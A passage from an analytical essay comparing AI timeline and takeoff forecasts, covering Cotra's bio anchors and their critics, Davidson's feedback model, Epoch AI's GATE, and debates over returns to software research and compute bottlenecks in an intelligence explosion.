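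The price correction is the easiest of these to assess because accepting it doesn't require a new view of AI. Cotra had used an older chip as her reference, rental prices instead of what large companies pay, and too low a figure for how fully developers use their chips. Correcting these gave factors of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5.

The change of target is much harder to classify. In 2020 Cotra pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, above all scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI researchers and engineers would be enough. This is an easier task, and it also weakened her main argument for long horizons, that a transformative model must learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. The weights changed partly because the target did, so comparing the 2020 and 2022 weights does not show how far Cotra had changed her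 mind about what training requires.

Cotra had a substantive reason for switching to an easier milestone. If AI makes AI research ten times faster, ten years of remaining work takes one year, so the easier milestone arrives only slightly before the harder one. Her 2020 equations left out this research feedback, and she brought it into her forecast by redefining the target, without adding it to the model. A reader who thinks researchers lack compute more than labour would dispute the tenfold speed-up, but would find no setting for it in the spreadsheet.

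### Alexander's explanation for the late date

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander tried to work out why Cotra's date was so late. He compared the growth rates that Cotra and Davidson had assumed with Epoch AI's figures for actual growth. They had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well. Their main mistake was about algorithmic efficiency, which they expected to grow 1.3-fold a year but which grew threefold. On a logarithmic scale, this mistake accounts for about three quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

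Cotra started from the 16-month halving time in the image-recognition study and lengthened it because she expected slower progress on broad abilities than on a narrow, well-defined test. Alexander pointed to later research suggesting the opposite, since researchers had already found most of the easy improvements on the old image task but had many left to find at the frontier. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three recent estimates of the halving time for language models, ranging from six to eight months.

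Signs of the error had appeared much earlier. A reader of Cotra's 2022 update had heard that newer data suggested a halving time of one year, and asked whether she still believed it was two and a half. That December, Epoch AI published an estimate of nine months.

Alexander did not blame the anchor weights, because he thought the high and low anchors roughly cancel. He expected that keeping only the middle anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would hardly change the result. In the simplified model, putting all of the anchors' 90% on the medium horizon moves the median only from 2049 to 2048.

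His argument that METR's measurements had ruled out the shortest horizon was less convincing. He reasoned that AI could already do most tasks that take people seconds, yet the world had not been transformed. But METR's horizon describes the difficulty of a task, while Cotra's concerns feedback during training. If a model learns mostly from predicting the next word and can then do programming tasks that take people hours, that is, if anything, evidence that short-horizon training can achieve more than she expected.

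### How far the weights could have moved the date

Alexander concluded that correcting the rate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. This holds in the simplified model, where the correction moves the median from 2049 to 2033. However, the simplified model lets algorithms improve forever, while Cotra limited the total gain. She allowed only about a hundredfold improvement under the lifetime anchor, because she thought that anchors requiring less compute left less room to improve.

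Without these limits, the simplified model with the superforecasters' trends gives a median of 2054, far from the result Hadshar and the institute obtained. Applying the same 1,000-fold limit to every anchor gives a median of 2085, with 22% by 2050 and 37% by 2070, close to their 20% and 35%. With that limit and Cotra's other inputs, tripling efficiency every year moves the median by only a year, to 2048, because algorithms reach the limit in 2026 and then stop improving. A user has to both correct the rate and raise the limit to get the early date.

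Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research published his own version of the model in 2022, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He thought the evolution and genome anchors implausible and cut their combined weight from 20% to 4%. He also assumed faster algorithms and a transformative model that runs on less computation than the brain. His best guess gave a median of about 2036, and a more aggressive version gave about 2032. Entering only his weights in the simplified model shows how much of the change in the forecast came from them.

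| Change to the simplified model | Median |
|---|---|
| None | 2049 |
| All anchor weight on the medium horizon | 2048 |
| Hobbhahn's best-guess weights | 2046 |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive weights | 2040 |
| All anchor weight on the short horizon | 2037 |
| Algorithms three times as efficient each year, gain limited to 1,000-fold | 2048 |
| The same, limited to 100,000-fold | 2038 |
| The same, no limit | 2033 |

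Hobbhahn's best-guess weights account for about three of the sixteen years by which he moved the date, and his aggressive weights account for about nine of twenty. To reach 2033 by changing only the weights, he would have to put 42% on the lifetime anchor, 48% on the short-horizon anchor and nothing on the other four. Cotra had given those two anchors 5% and 20%, and few of her critics proposed weights so heavily concentrated on two anchors.

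The weights were therefore not the most important parameter for the error that Alexander set out to explain, though reviewers had argued most about the horizons. But he went too far in suggesting that differences between the horizons matter little compared with exponential trends. A user who puts all the anchors' weight on the long horizon gets a median of 2063 at the earliest, 26 years later than one who puts it all on the short horizon. This difference wasn't visible in Cotra's mixture because her weights were balanced around the middle.

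The recalculation Alexander cited, John Crox's update of Davidson's model, also gives the training requirement a larger role than Alexander did. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025) appears to be that recalculation. Using Epoch AI's growth rates moved its date for full economic automation from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, with the old growth rates, moved the date to 2032. Both changes together moved it to late 2028. The requirement, which anchor weights determine in Cotra's model, therefore mattered slightly more than the growth rates.

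The evidence for the lower requirement came from AI systems that already existed rather than from biology. Crox guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and used Davidson's assumptions to estimate how much more compute would automate the rest. He conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data, but rearranging Cotra's anchors could not have added any information about those systems.

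Hobbhahn had also noticed that Cotra treated the requirement as uncertain but gave single values to the rates of progress in algorithms and hardware prices. The spread of many decades in her graphs therefore came from the anchors. A reader could easily take it for her whole uncertainty, but it did not include her uncertainty about algorithms, on which she had done, as she put it, "very little research".

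## Feedback from AI to AI research in the Full Takeoff Model and GATE

In Cotra's spreadsheet, algorithms and chips improved at rates that did not depend on how capable AI had become. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, replaced those rates with equations in which AI does a growing share of the research. His main interest was takeoff, the time from very useful AI to AI that can do all mental work. But the equations also give a date for AGI, which he defined as AI that can do practically every cognitive task as well as a human professional.

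### From 20% of tasks to all of them

Davidson divided cognitive work into tasks and weighted each by what people earned from it in 2020. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, takeoff begins when AI can "readily" automate 20% of this work, meaning organisations would profit from making the necessary changes and could make them within a year. Workers earn about half of the world's $100 trillion annual output, so a fifth of their earnings is about $10 trillion a year.

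The effective FLOP gap is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do 100% of the tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess was 10,000, or four orders of magnitude, but he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

The evidence for this number is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, and Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Data on human brains suggest about two orders of magnitude. A 10% larger brain is associated with roughly five extra IQ points, so, "extrapolating heroically", a brain ten times larger would gain 120 points. A network ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute.

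Davidson based the top of the gap on Cotra's median requirement of 10^35 FLOP, which he multiplied by ten because he thought AGI would be harder to build than transformative AI. His best guess is that, with 2020 algorithms, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10^32 FLOP and all of them at 10^36. The model interpolates between those points using what the full *Takeoff speeds report* calls a "pretty hacky method".

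### One turn of the loop

The full report explains the feedback with a simplified model of research on algorithms, which Davidson calls software:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

I is the research input in a year, L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI performs. If f is 0, humans do everything, and if f is 1, AI does. A second equation turns research into progress:

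growth of software = r × growth of cumulative research input

Economists call such models semi-endogenous, meaning that progress depends on how much research people pay for and that each doubling of software takes more research than the last. Davidson set r at 1.25, half the 2.5 that data on image recognition suggested, as Cotra had roughly halved her rate of algorithmic progress.

With f at 0, Davidson expected research input to grow by about 25% a year, which makes software grow by 31%. Suppose that cheaper chips and higher spending bring the growth of effective compute to 100%, his rough figure. (These are continuous rates, so 100% means multiplying by about 2.7 each year.) If AI then takes over 20% of research tasks, the loop runs as follows:

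1. Human effort still grows at 25% and the compute running AI researchers at 100%, so research input grows at 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%.
2. Software grows at 1.25 × 40% = 50%.
3. Effective compute grows at 119% instead of 100%. A year of this covers about half an order of magnitude, or an eighth of the gap.
4. If tasks are spread evenly across the gap, AI can now do about 30% of them.

On the second turn, research input grows at 53%, software at 67% and effective compute at 135%. The acceleration depends on f continuing to rise. If AI never got past 20% of tasks, the growth of effective compute would settle at 125% a year. The actual loop also starts more slowly than this, because cumulative input takes years to grow as fast as annual input.

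Davidson's model has similar loops for chips and for spending. Chip research needs physical equipment that AI cannot replace, and manufacturers have to produce a new design before anyone can use it. In the spending loop, AI raises world output, and some of the extra output pays for more compute. In the simplified version of the model, AI starts to contribute more than the growth of human investment once it does about 25% of the tasks in software and chip research, while the figure for spending is about 45%.

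Davidson supposed that by the time f reaches 1, doubling software would take 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times his estimate for the early 2020s, and that a developer could run 100 million AGIs on the problem. Dividing the researcher-years by the number of AGIs gives a doubling time of about two weeks, though his report gives about a month. Without new chips, later doublings get shorter only if r is greater than 1.

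### Removing the feedback

A user would hold f at 0 to remove the feedback without changing anything else. Davidson described nearly this case when he asked how fast takeoff would be if developers only ever used their AIs for demonstrations. His best-guess inputs give a takeoff of about 12 years without automation and about 5 years with it.

The effect on the date of AGI is similar. Davidson's best guess was 2044, and he estimated that about six years of the difference from Cotra's forecast came from the help of earlier AI systems. Adding those years back gives about 2050. The takeoff figures give nearly the same date. If AI can automate 20% of tasks in 2039, five years before his AGI date, a 12-year takeoff ends in 2051.

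Even when f is 0, AI affects its own development by attracting money. At "wake up" in the model, AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors notice. Spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples each year until it reaches a cap. Someone who thinks AI will be useless to researchers may still expect this investment, so it makes sense to keep it when f is 0. But this means the 12-year takeoff still includes an effect of AI's progress on AI development.

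In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) traces AI's effect on any field of research to the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress. Davidson's f is the first of these, the share of tasks. Other settings in Davidson's model can weaken the feedback, but they also change something else.

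| Change | Effect on the feedback before AGI | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hold f at 0 in research | Removes it | Human research is unaffected |
| Shrink the gap towards zero | Leaves it almost no time to work | AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks almost at once |
| Tighten the bottlenecks | Weakens it | Hiring more human researchers helps less too |
| Lower r | Weakens it | Human research also achieves less |

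Bottlenecks, the least obvious of these, are the tasks AI cannot do, which in the full model limit how much research gains from the tasks it can. Davidson's best guess is that automating a share x of the tasks multiplies research by at least 1/(1−x) and at most 1/(1−x)^3, so automating half of them multiplies it by between 2 and 8. Tightening the bottlenecks lowers the maximum until it meets the minimum, but automating half the tasks still doubles research, because the people who used to do them move to the other half. Davidson has called this instant reallocation unrealistic for AI that replaces a whole job, but reasonable for a tool that speeds up part of one.

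The full model also assigns a fixed share of software research to computers running experiments. If the bottlenecks are tight enough, a shortage of experiments can cancel most of what AI researchers add. The shortage would also cancel most of what human researchers add, so this setting represents the view that compute limits research, not the view that AI makes a poor researcher.

Changing the gap raises a similar problem. With the training requirement fixed, a smaller gap delays AGI because AI becomes useful to researchers only shortly before it can replace them. A user who doubts the feedback could therefore get close to 2050 by making the gap tiny. But the model would then show AI going from modest usefulness to full automation almost immediately, which few people with that doubt would expect.

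Epoch AI, which programmed the model, also ran it 10,000 times with inputs drawn between Davidson's conservative and aggressive values. The median date for AGI was 2043, though *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the mathematical account on the model's website, gives 2045. A tenth of the runs had not reached AGI by 2100. Every run includes the feedback equations, so even this range of results gives no weight to the view that f stays at 0.

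### What faster growth does to the effect

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives 2040 as the model's date with Davidson's settings, four years earlier than the date in his summary. The difference probably comes from an option that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by running the trained AI for longer. Davidson found that including this option made his best-guess date about five years earlier.

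The AI Futures Project reports that, with newer data on compute and algorithms, the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Faster growth explains only part of this, since John Crox also had to lower the training requirement in his update to get a date before 2030.

Faster growth in effective compute also reduces the time that feedback can save. Davidson expected human investment alone to take about 12 years to cross the gap, and estimated that feedback would bring AGI forward by six years. Crox, using Epoch AI's later figures, had effective compute growing about 12-fold a year. At that rate, four orders of magnitude take less than four years without any help from AI, so feedback during takeoff could bring AGI forward by less than four years. The growth may not last, since much of it comes from spending that companies cannot keep multiplying. If it slows before AI can do most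 research, feedback matters more again.

### Feedback through investment in GATE

Davidson chose growth rates for spending before and after "wake up" instead of modeling why companies invest, and called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates spending within the model. Investment in chips and research increases effective compute, which lets AI take over more of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment.

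In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much to invest over time to maximize the population's total consumption, with future consumption counting for less. In the basic version, the planner has perfect foresight and knows how much compute it takes to automate each share of the work. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the paper, thought GATE showed better than Davidson's model how money from automation pays for new chip factories.

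GATE has two optional components that users can switch on or off:

- The uncertainty component takes away the planner's perfect foresight. Investors have beliefs about how much compute automation requires and revise them as they see results. Epoch AI expected this to reduce investment and slow automation.
- The externalities component makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to the rest of society. The user decides how much to ignore, and the planner then spends less on research than would be best.

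These two settings are true switches, but they control how well the planner invests. With both on, AI still raises output, which still pays for AI. Other settings, such as the returns to research, the cost of expanding quickly and the physical limits on chips, can weaken this loop further.

Removing the feedback is harder to define in GATE than in Davidson's model, where f can be set to 0 while spending follows its preset path. GATE has no preset path, because its planner chooses investment based on what AI will earn. To keep AI's earnings from affecting investment, a user would have to supply a spending forecast, and the date of AGI would then depend mostly on that forecast.

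With median parameters, GATE gives AGI in 2034, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. This is about ten years earlier than Davidson's best guess, but the difference can't be attributed to the planner, because Epoch AI published GATE two years later and the two models use different inputs. Epoch AI presents GATE mainly as a tool for policymakers, economists and AI researchers to explore how automation might affect growth, investment and work. For example, users can choose whether people who lose their jobs to AI move straight to other tasks or never work again. Epoch AI calls the release "an initial step", and lists among its limitations that it leaves out training data and reduces all algorithmic progress to a single number.

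### Assumptions the two models share

Both models take the training requirement from the biological anchors approach. For the 10,000 runs, Davidson used Cotra's distribution, raised every requirement tenfold and cut the probability that AGI needs more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%. He also tried a distribution with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, which moved the median date from 2043 to late 2033. The requirement can therefore matter more than the feedback, and Davidson ranked it first among the parameters that affect takeoff speed. As with Cotra's anchors, no value of the requirement represents the view that AGI needs a new kind of algorithm.

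The other shared assumption is a fixed list of tasks that AI takes over as effective compute grows. Davidson's model divides AI research into such tasks. In GATE's overview, the tasks belong to the economy as a whole, and research speeds up because there is more money to spend on it, although *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes both models as dividing AI research into tasks that AI gradually automates. Epoch AI acknowledged that, in reality, new tasks may appear as AI automates the old ones.

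Davidson knew that jobs are hard to automate in pieces. He treated this as a reason to make the gap smaller, because if AI that can do part of a job is of little use, the first useful AI will be close to AI that can do everything. A smaller gap fairly represents the view that AI will hardly help researchers until it can replace them. But the model can't represent the view that AI will improve many of a researcher's decisions without taking over any task, because its equations don't allow research to speed up while f stays at 0.

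The gap also could not represent every kind of sudden jump in AI's abilities. Davidson assigned a probability of about 6% to a large jump around the human level, and accounted for it outside the model by adding about ten percentage points to his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year.

Later models still use a percentage of research that AI can do. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032, assuming that compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates. A reader who disagrees with those rates can change them in the model, but still has to accept that research can be divided up well enough for "99%" to be meaningful.

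## Returns to software research as the test for an intelligence explosion

Once AI does all of the research, the share of automated tasks cannot rise, so any further acceleration must come from another source. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think AI will improve itself faster than new ideas get harder to find. Sceptics expect the growing difficulty to outweigh these improvements. Economists and forecasters have restated this dispute as whether r, the returns to software research, is greater than 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from past data that feedback from AI improving itself could overcome diminishing returns.

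### How r decides the outcome

Let S be the level of software, meaning how much AI research labour a fixed stock of chips can supply. In a standard model from growth economics,

growth rate of S = c × L^λ × S^(−β)

L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ says how much extra labour speeds up research. It is usually below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β says how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. When AI does the research, L is proportional to S, which gives

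growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β exceeds 1. The equation belongs to the family of bending curves dx/dt = g·x^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β.

Each doubling of software takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling takes a month. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, or a thousandfold improvement, take just under six months, and software becomes infinite before the end of the eighth month. If r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last. Ten doublings then take 20 months, and software never becomes infinite.

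The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, but not by how much. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought also has a median r of 1.2, but with an exponent of 0.3 on labour and a β of 0.25, so each doubling takes only 3% less time than the last.

Researchers can estimate r before AI does any research. For software to grow at a steady rate, extra labour must exactly offset the increasing difficulty, so λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software. Dividing the growth rate of software by that of labour gives r. This estimate assumes that AI researchers will face the same returns as the human researchers in the data.

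### Where the 60% comes from

Davidson and Houlden simulate what happens after AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They hold compute constant. Their best data on r come from Epoch AI's work on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. They made five adjustments to reach an estimate of 1.2, and used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, a factor of three in each direction.

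The last column of this table applies the same threefold range to every figure along the way.

| Step | Median r | Share of the range above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | 65% |
| Count gains in capability as well | 2.8 | 97% |
| Add improvements made after the main training run | 4 | 100% |
| Remove growth in compute for experiments | 3 | 100% |
| Remove growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | 74% |
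| Allow for returns getting worse by 2030 | 1.2 | 58% |

The distribution gives equal probability to equal ratios. Its range, from 0.4 to 3.6, spans a factor of 9, and the part above 1 spans a factor of 3.6, so the share above 1 is ln 3.6 / ln 9, or 58%. This is the "about 60%" that Forethought gives for the chance that progress accelerates after the initial boost from automation, and it can be calculated from the distribution without running the simulation.

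Lowering the bottom of the range to 0.2 would reduce the share to ln 3.6 / ln 18, or 44%, and make an explosion unlikely instead of likely. It would also lower the median to 0.85. Widening the range at both ends, to 0.2 and 7.2, would keep the median at 1.2 and give a share of 55%. With a distribution of this shape, the share is above 50% whenever the median is above 1, so the argument is about the five adjustments.

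The second row of the table affects the result most. More efficient training lets a developer build a more capable model, and Davidson and Houlden had to decide how many extra copies of the old model this is worth. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a doubling of training efficiency is worth 1.7 doublings of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5. They used 2. Without this step, the final median would be about 0.6, and only 27% of the range would be above 1. In an appendix, they ignored capability and still put r between 1 and 2, but they also left out the three reductions at the bottom of the table.

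An explosion may be short even if software research passes the test. In Forethought's model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden put 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. If r starts at 1.2, it reaches 1 about a sixth of the way to those limits, and progress then begins to slow.

AI progress can still speed up considerably if r is below 1. Davidson and Houlden expect automation to make software progress about eight times faster at the outset. If r is 0.8, everything else is set to their median estimates and software has no limit, the following year would bring about 2.4 years of AI progress at recent rates. Their best-known result is a 60% chance that at least three years of progress will happen within a single year. That figure depends heavily on the initial speed-up, and it is close to the chance that r exceeds 1 only by coincidence.

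### Two thresholds instead of one

The test above applies only after AI has taken over all research. Tadepalli (2026) dropped that assumption and divided AI progress into two parts in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. An explosion requires returns above 1 on both. If only efficiency improves fast enough, research has to wait for humans to do the remaining tasks. If only capability improves fast enough, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

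For efficiency, Tadepalli divided a continuous growth rate of 0.92 a year by 0.86, the continuous growth rate of staff at leading AI companies, and got returns of 1.07. For capability, he combined the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long research tasks take people. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work left to humans, which leads to returns of 3.45.

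In Tadepalli's simulations, efficiency passes the test in 56% of runs and capability in 85%, but both pass in 49%. He warned against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. He found that learning the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%.

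That growth rate is a weighted average of four estimates. The first, 1.17, is based on the fall in the price of running AI at a fixed level of performance. It gets half the weight, and the other three get a sixth each. Two of those, 0.99 and 0.92, are close to the average, but the third is only 0.09 because it counts only the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale. It comes from a study that retrained old AI designs and found that most of the gains since 2012 came from changes that help more as training runs get bigger.

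The low estimate matters because compute stays fixed in a software intelligence explosion. If most improvements help only in bigger training runs, the other three estimates are weak evidence of what AI researchers could achieve with the chips they already have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes this dependence on scale as a compute bottleneck that earlier analyses ignored. It also notes that some of those analyses underestimated software progress, which would make such an explosion more likely.

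Efficiency returns would be about 0.1 if only the 0.09 value were used, and 1.26 if it were left out. Averaging hides this disagreement, whereas in a mixture, a sixth of the runs would have had returns near 0.1 and no explosion.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tested whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculated that, with returns to research of about 1, each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive for the feedback to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7.

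To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, and they thought the engineers had probably overestimated their productivity gain. They concluded that progress was not yet self-sustaining. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and they expected the gain per point to keep rising.

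### Compute as a second parameter

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli's model leaves these experiments out. A sceptic may accept a high r and still think a fixed supply of experiments will stop the explosion. In Forethought's chain of adjustments, the lack of extra compute for experiments lowers r only from 4 to 3.

Economists would express the sceptic's view with a second parameter, the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one research input can replace another. Here the inputs are thought and experiments. If σ is above 1, enough thought can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits progress. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what an explosion requires in each case.

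| σ | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | The test is still whether r exceeds 1 |
| Exactly 1 | λ × labour's share > β | Only labour's share of the research input counts |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu thought it fairly implausible that ideas would get easier to find, because human researchers could then cause an explosion without AI.

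Davidson and Houlden assume that σ is exactly 1. They call this assumption important, but their 60% estimate doesn't account for uncertainty about it. Their median inputs are a λ of 0.6, a labour share of one half and a β of 0.25, which give an r of 1.2. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put compute's share of the research input at about two thirds, which leaves one third for labour. Using that labour share in Davidson and Houlden's calculation lowers r to 0.8.

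The table shows σ acting as a switch in the long run, with explosions possible at 1 and practically impossible just below it, but a value slightly below 1 can allow an enormous acceleration first. If labour and compute start out equally important, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)). The maximum is 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if it is 0.83, and more than 500,000 if it is 0.95. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a similar example, in which a σ of about 0.83 lets unlimited AI labour speed up software progress about thirtyfold. Whether AI could make ten years of progress in one therefore depends on how far σ is below 1.

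Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond to such a change by buying far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are good substitutes. This method gave an estimate of 2.58.

They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its newest models, since researchers may need experiments that large. As models grew, the cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this definition, the same data gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

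Neither estimate is reliable. If raw compute were the right input, allowing for the size of training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The second estimate has a worse problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time and assumed that it was always a third of training compute. As they acknowledged, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments a company could run stayed constant. The estimate was meant to show how companies adjust that number, so a result near zero may be largely due to the assumption. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later called the findings inconclusive.

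A wide distribution for σ from 0 to 2.58 would mostly cover values, such as 1.3, that neither definition supports. The dispute is about which quantity belongs in the equation, and better data on wages and chip prices would not settle it. Evidence on whether improvements discovered with small models also work in large ones would help. Josephson identifies this question as a key crux in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. If the improvements do carry over, researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, and the first definition is closer to the truth.

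### A model without an explosion

Parker Whitfill also worked with Ben Snodin and Joel Becker on *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, the forecast that ties AI's time horizon to compute. It assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments. Once growth settles down, their model gives

growth rate of algorithms = (λ/β) × growth rate of experimental compute

The ratio λ/β appears here too, but λ now applies to compute instead of labour. No value of the ratio can cause an explosion, because better algorithms do not produce more chips. A user who expects an explosion therefore can't represent that view by changing a parameter.

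Whitfill, Snodin and Becker note in their abstract that their model "precludes the possibility of a software-only singularity", another name for an intelligence explosion. They add that the forecast holds only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins. An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, and the result stays the same if their number grows about as fast as compute. The model would include the feedback that drives an explosion only if the supply of labour depended on the quality of the algorithms.

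The choice has a large effect on the dates. OpenAI's projections imply that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the past trend continues. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. These forecasts assume no explosion, so a reader who gives one a substantial chance should combine them with a forecast for the case in which it happens.

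### The test based on research taste

The AI Futures Project applies the threshold to a different quantity, research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the group argues that improvements in taste would be the main cause of any software intelligence explosion. It considers taste a more natural measure than Davidson and Houlden's, which converts every improvement into an equivalent number of extra AI workers.

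The group tests whether progress would accelerate after full automation if only taste improved, with no extra compute and no better coding. It calls this case a taste-only singularity. Taste replaces labour in the equation for software growth, and progress accelerates if m, the number of times taste doubles each time software doubles, is larger than β.

In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315, so m/β is 0.79 and the case fails the test. The group states the result in terms of how much AI speeds up research. Each doubling of that speed-up takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, or 20% longer. By the same measure, Forethought's median r of 1.2 would make each doubling 11% shorter than the last.

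The simulations vary widely around the median. The doublings get shorter in 38% of them, and shrink at least as fast in 17% of them as in the group's earlier takeoff model for the scenario *AI 2027*, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before.

The value of m depends on judgements about how much more a top researcher gets out of each experiment than a typical one, and how quickly AI's taste will improve. The group estimated the second from how fast AI has moved through the human range on other skills. A reader's summary posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the first as 3.7 for a researcher better than 99.9% of the others, or about three standard deviations above the median. The model extrapolates from there. By that extrapolation, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good, and the reader did not know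 whether this was realistic.

In the full model, compute keeps growing, so AI can still become superintelligent quickly in simulations that fail the test. With Eli Lifland's parameters, the model gives a 43% chance that superintelligence follows within three years of the Automated Coder. Lifland raised this to 60% in his own forecast, largely because the model leaves out the possibility that AI also automates chip research, chip production and the wider economy.

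The AI Futures Model also treats the compute bottleneck differently. It models coding labour and experiment compute as slight complements, with a σ of about 0.87. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, any σ below 1 rules out an explosion unless ideas get easier to find, because AI contributes only labour and a fixed supply of experiments limits what labour can achieve. In the AI Futures Model, research effort is taste multiplied by the output of experiments. Better taste gets more out of every experiment, so a fixed supply of them doesn't prevent an explosion. Two forecasters who agree that σ is 0.87 could therefore disagree about whether an explosion is possible if they disagree about whether taste can keep improving without more experiments to learn from.

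## The superexponential option in the AI 2027 timelines forecast

The returns to software research matter most once AI does all of the research. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project forecast when AI could take over the coding, which is an earlier step. It published the forecast alongside *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. The forecast extrapolated METR's time horizons. Nobody knew whether these would keep growing exponentially or speed up, so the forecasters put weights on three curves.

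### Three curves and their weights

In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) tried to predict when an AI company would first have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per research engineer using 5% of its compute.

The simpler of the forecast's two models starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and estimates when the horizon will be long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median requirement was about 250 hours of work, while Lifland's was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought a six-month horizon on real work would be enough, but he set the requirement on METR's scale much higher because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and the people METR timed were not the best experts.

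METR had found that horizons doubled every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a current doubling time of 4.5 months and divided their probability among three ways it might change.

| Curve | Each doubling takes | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
| Exponential | The same time | 45% | 50% |
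| Subexponential | 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |

The AI 2027 timelines forecast gives two main reasons for the superexponential curve. One is the recent speed-up in METR's data, though it rests on few data points. The other is that, at least for people, going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. A working month is 20 days, or 4.3 doublings of a day, so on this curve the step from one month to two takes 63% as long as the step from one day to two.

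### A date that hardly depends on the starting point

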